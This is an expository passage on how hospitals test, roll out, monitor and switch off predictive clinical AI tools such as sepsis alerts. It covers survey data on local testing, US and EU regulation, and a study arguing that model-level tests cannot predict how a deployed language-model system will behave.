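A hospital needs three kinds of data for this test: the scores the model would have given, the times staff ordered tests and treatments, and what happened to the patients. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes an example from the University of California, Davis, where a model predicts which patients will have an unplanned hospital stay or emergency visit in the next 12 months, so that care managers can offer them help. The researchers made predictions from one year of records and checked them against the following year's, comparing predicted with actual visits by race and ethnicity, gender and neighbourhood deprivation.

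This comparison can show that a model underestimates hospital use in one group, but not that hospital use is the wrong label. To check the label, doctors would have to read the charts of some low-scoring patients and judge who needed help.

Testing a model on past records can also make it look better than it will be on the ward. For example, the record system may file a blood result under the time the nurse drew the blood, although the laboratory reported it two hours later. A test that uses the earlier time gives the model information it would not yet have had on the ward.

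### Running the model silently

A silent trial avoids that problem because the model can use only data that have already arrived. The hospital needs a live connection to its records and enough time to collect cases. To estimate sensitivity to within ten percentage points, it needs about 90 patients with the condition. If 4% of patients have sepsis, as on the invented ward, it must follow roughly 2,300 patients.

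The hospital can use the trial to compare how many alerts each ward would receive at each hour with the staff on duty. Accuracy is also easier to interpret before launch, because the tool cannot yet change the outcomes it predicts.

A silent trial can also expose a poor label if a clinician who is not treating the patients reads a sample of alerts each day and notes whether they would have changed the patients' care. If staff had already started treatment in most cases, the tool has the wrong target or warns too late, even if its AUROC is high. The hospital should decide in advance what the reviewer will do if they find an untreated patient in danger. Stepping in would slightly disturb the trial, but leaving the patient untreated would be hard to defend.

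A silent trial cannot show whether anyone will respond to the alerts. Duke used its silent trial to count the patients Sepsis Watch would flag, but nurses did not learn how to make their calls about the alerts effective until after launch.

### Introducing the tool in stages or at random

Introducing a tool in one or two wards first gives the hospital time to discover problems, such as alerts that go to the wrong person or take 20 minutes to answer instead of five. Logs record how often staff respond, but someone has to watch or interview the staff to discover the extra work they do to make the tool useful.

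To measure the effect on patients, the hospital also needs a comparison group. It can switch the alerts on ward by ward in random order, as researchers did in the Saudi sepsis trial, or choose at random which patients or clinicians the alerts cover. Software can easily randomize patients, but a doctor who sees alerts for half of her patients may start to treat the other half differently. The trial would then underestimate the tool's effect.

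Most hospitals have too few patients to detect a realistic benefit. If 15% of patients with sepsis die and a tool would lower that to 13.5%, a trial needs about 17,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A hospital that treats 1,200 patients with sepsis a year would need about 14 years to enroll that many. It could instead join a trial with other hospitals, or measure how quickly patients get a treatment that research has shown to work.

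### Monitoring and switching off

After launch, the hospital needs regular counts of alerts and responses, and data on patients' outcomes. A sudden fall in alerts can reveal a broken rule or data connection. Accuracy is harder to interpret once staff act on the scores. The hospital could keep a comparison group by withholding alerts for a small random share of patients, which is easiest to justify before there is good evidence that the alerts help.

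Monitoring achieves little if nobody can act on the results. An institution needs a named person with the authority to switch the tool off, limits agreed in advance for when to do so, and a way to stop the alerts without waiting for the vendor. It also needs a plan for care without the tool, since staff may have stopped doing the checks it replaced.

Many hospitals divide responsibility for evaluating their models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 74% of hospitals with predictive AI held more than one person or group accountable, and a quarter named four. Dividing responsibility may bring in more expertise, but it can also leave a nurse who gets a faulty alert unsure whom to call. The survey did not cover who could switch a model off.

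The table shows which failures each check can detect. It omits switching the tool off because that limits the harm from a failure but does not detect it.

| Failure | Past records | Silent trial | Staged or randomised introduction | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Only if doctors also review charts | Only if clinicians judge a sample of alerts | Indirectly, if patients do not benefit | Not if it uses the same label |
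| Poor local accuracy | Yes | Yes | Partly, because treatment changes outcomes | Partly, for the same reason |
| Excessive alerts | An estimate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ignored advice | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the software logs responses |
| Hidden repair work | No | No | Only if someone observes or interviews staff | Only if someone observes or interviews staff |
| Drift | Only past drift, by comparing years | Only during the trial | Rarely, because it is usually short | Yes, though its cause may be unclear |
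| No patient benefit | No | No | Yes, with random assignment and enough patients | Only with a comparison group |

### What hospitals say they check

A 2025 paper by Nong and colleagues in *Health Affairs* used a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% tested them for bias, according to Healthcare Dive.

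These figures seem to count only hospitals that tested most or all of their models, so news reports of them don't show that the other 39% tested nothing. In Chang and colleagues' analysis of the same survey, 63% of hospitals had tested most or all of their models for accuracy, and another 17% had tested some or a few.

By 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their record systems. Among those hospitals, 82% had tested at least some models for accuracy, 74% had tested some for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored some after launch. For each check, fewer than half of the remaining hospitals said they had not done it. For accuracy, 15% of respondents did not know whether any models had been tested, although the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT.

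The next table gives the share of hospitals that had checked most or all of their models in 2024.

| Hospitals using predictive AI | Accuracy | Bias | Evaluation or monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |

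These answers probably overstate how well hospitals check their tools. A hospital could count a single test on a few months of records as testing, and the survey did not ask what the results were or whether the hospital changed anything because of them. Hospitals also tested models for billing and outpatient follow-up less often than models for clinical care, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. The care-management algorithm that ranked patients by cost was for outpatient follow-up.

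In the 2025 survey that Richwine and colleagues analysed, 69% of hospitals used predictive AI. The questions had changed, so this figure does not show that any hospitals had stopped using it. The share using generative AI, which includes language models, had more than doubled in a year to 77%. The paper does not report how many hospitals tested either kind.

### Why smaller hospitals test less

In these data, accuracy testing differs more by system membership than by hospital size. The gap is 35 percentage points between independent hospitals and members of a system, compared with nine between the smallest and largest hospitals. A small hospital in a large system can rely on analysts at headquarters, but an independent one has to employ its own.

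Other results fit this explanation. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that testing was more common at hospitals with higher profit margins and at those that built their own models. Staff who can build a model can usually test one too, but only 23% of the independent hospitals in Chang and colleagues' data used models they had developed themselves, compared with 55% of hospitals in health systems.

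Small hospitals also have too few cases to measure a tool's sensitivity precisely. If a hospital treats 30 patients with sepsis in a year and its tool catches 18, the measured sensitivity is 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 42% to 75%. If ten such hospitals pooled their records, the range would narrow to between 54% and 65%. However, a pooled figure could hide one hospital where the tool works badly.

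### Who has to check under US rules

None of the main federal rules requires a hospital to test a predictive tool's accuracy on its own patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, mainly by placing duties on the companies that make them. A 2016 law excludes some decision support software from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, and it must work with medical information and support a health professional's decisions. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and the maker must not intend her to rely primarily on the software.

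Drug-interaction warnings usually meet these conditions. Predictive scores are harder to classify. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, software that estimates long-term heart risk from established clinical data can fall outside the definition of a device, but predicting an imminent event would make it one. By that reasoning, software that warns that sepsis will begin within hours seems to be a device.

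In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on software that gives a single recommendation. It does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the other conditions hold. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA did not change its reading of the law or explain how developers should decide what is clinically appropriate. The day after it issued this guidance, the FDA withdrew separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

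A second set of rules covers disclosure. Since January 2025, companies that supply predictive tools with federally certified record software have had to give users 31 pieces of information about each tool, including who paid for it, its intended use, the data it was trained on, how it performed and how the developer would monitor it. The companies have also had to manage the tools' risks. A rule called HTI-5 removes both duties from 28 December 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's commentary *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

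The federal health-IT office argued that clinicians rarely opened these "model cards", that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. When proposing the change, it also said there was "no publicly available evidence" that disclosure had led hospitals to test algorithms locally or remove bad ones, Healthcare Dive reported. A large majority of public comments opposed the change. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital teams that buy and oversee software, not bedside clinicians.

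The lack of evidence is a weak argument for removing the disclosure duty, because the office proposed removing it less than a year after it began. But supporters cannot credit the duty with the rise in local testing between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, which came before it took effect. From 28 December, a hospital that wants the information the duty covered will have to ask for it, preferably in the contract and again with each new version. Nonalgorithmic notes that many tools inside record systems fall outside FDA review, which leaves the nondiscrimination rule as the only federal minimum for them. A tool could satisfy that rule while missing two-thirds of sepsis cases in every group of patients.

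The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most US hospitals, comes closer to asking for the checks described here. In September 2025, it and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance advising hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool, check the tool for local risks and bias, and monitor it after launch. The guidance was voluntary, so a hospital could ignore it without losing accreditation.

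In the European Union, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally counts as a medical device, even if a doctor can check its reasoning. Most such software needs an outside assessment before sale. The EU's AI Act will also require organisations that use high-risk systems to monitor them, assign trained people to oversee them and suspend use if they find a serious risk. The EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

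### Whether to make local testing compulsory

The main argument for compulsory testing is that a tool's accuracy can differ greatly between hospitals. The first Epic sepsis model had AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 across hospitals in one network, so a good average would not have protected patients where the model was least accurate. Voluntary testing also leaves the largest gaps at independent hospitals, which may have the least power to demand information from a vendor.

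The main argument against testing the tool at every hospital is cost. A small hospital might pay for a test that is too imprecise to be useful, or give up a tool that helps its patients. Some models also transfer well, as Sepsis Watch did in Ohio, and making hundreds of hospitals repeat the same analysis would waste staff time.

A legal requirement could also set the wrong objective. If the law required an AUROC, a hospital could comply by using the vendor's label and including scores calculated after treatment began. The resulting AUROC could be high even if the tool's warnings came too late to help.

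A requirement that varied with a hospital's resources would avoid some of these problems. Vendors or regional groups could pool records and report each hospital's results, with a warning where the numbers are small. Even the smallest hospital could count the alerts during a silent trial and have a clinician read 50 of them. No study has compared hospitals with and without such a requirement, so its benefit to patients is unknown.

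### What a test of the model alone can establish

Language models raise the same problem in a new form, because one model can run inside many different products. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that tests of a model cannot establish how a system built on it will behave. By alignment they mean, roughly, how well a system does what its users need. They write deployed behaviour as

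B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S is the surrounding software, including its instructions and screens, and C is the context, such as the users, the task and the supervision.

One example is a pair of clinical tools that use the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and shows the first answer. The other makes the model ask for the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. Testing the model alone would not show a hospital which behaviour it will get.

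The researchers also tested three models with four sets of instructions, producing 180 transcripts. Trained coders scored, from 0 to 2, how well the answers helped a user check them. Instructions designed to support checking raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00, but GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 under every set. Llama 4 Scout's scores changed only slightly and were highest when it was set up as a plain chatbot.

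The argument is sound, but it shows only that knowing one of the three things behaviour depends on does not determine the result. Knowing one can still rule out a great deal. Researchers found from past records, without risk to anyone, that the first Epic sepsis model ranked patients at Michigan no better than chance before treatment began. A better screen or a more patient nurse could not have turned those scores into a useful early warning.

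In the experiment, the same instructions greatly changed one model's behavior but had no effect on another's, so a hospital could not test them with one model and assume they would work with the next. The transcripts also came from prepared tasks rather than clinics, so by the researchers' own standard they are evidence about interactions, not deployment. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that model tests remain useful for what they measure.

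They also respond to the objection that only model tests are cheap and consistent enough to compare many products. They propose testing models inside a few fixed sets of surrounding software and reporting exactly which combination produced each result. This would make comparisons fairer, but a hospital would still have to test the combination it uses, with its own staff.

Hospitals provide stronger evidence for the argument than the transcripts do. The kidney alert showed the same information at all six hospitals in its trial, but at the two non-teaching hospitals, more patients died with the alert than without it. If that difference was real, something about the setting caused it, and examining the alert alone would not have revealed the danger.

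### General-purpose systems

Most of these checks also work for an assistant built on a general-purpose language model. A hospital can run old notes through it, or save its comments on live notes without showing them to clinicians. The hospital can then give the assistant to a random half of its staff, as Penda did.

Testing on past records is harder when the tool writes answers, because a written answer has no single correct label. Doctors have to grade the answers, and the hospital has to run each case several times because the answers can vary. The results apply only to the combination of model, instructions, information sources and users that the hospital tested, so if the supplier replaces the model, the hospital needs to repeat at least the cheaper tests.

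Checks on outcomes may be the hardest to copy outside hospitals. A hospital can usually find out whether a patient died or was readmitted. A company whose assistant advises the public may never learn what happened to the people it advised, so it has to rely on ratings and continued use. Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that such measures show whether a system meets the company's goals, but not whether users can check what it tells them.

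### Tools that act without waiting for a clinician

A false alarm does more harm when the tool starts treatment automatically. On the hypothetical ward, the sepsis tool wrongly flags 163 patients. If a nurse examines them and rules out three-quarters, about 41 may receive unnecessary antibiotics, whereas all 163 will if the software orders the drugs automatically. A hospital that lets the tool order treatment should therefore accept fewer false alarms for each sepsis case it catches and set a higher alert threshold.

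The hospital also loses the record of clinicians' disagreement. A Medicare pilot that uses AI to review treatment requests shows why that record matters. In Texas, according to Nonalgorithmic, the software approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the figure to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved 58% of the requests that the software had not. The software may have referred doubtful cases to a person, so this is not necessarily an error rate. But if its decisions had been final, more than twice as many requests would have been denied, and nobody would have known how many of them a reviewer would have approved.

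A silent trial is more informative for a tool that starts treatments itself, because it records exactly which treatments the tool would have started. Doctors can review each one before any patient receives it. The hospital could then let the tool act only after a delay, so that staff can cancel a treatment, though this protects patients only if someone is monitoring the tool during that time.

The US legal exclusion for decision support depends on a professional being able to review the basis for a recommendation, so software that treats patients without that review would fall outside the exclusion. Such software also needs a faster way to be switched off. A committee that meets monthly can deal with a tool that sends too many messages, but a tool that orders drugs needs a limit that stops it automatically, such as a maximum number of orders per hour.
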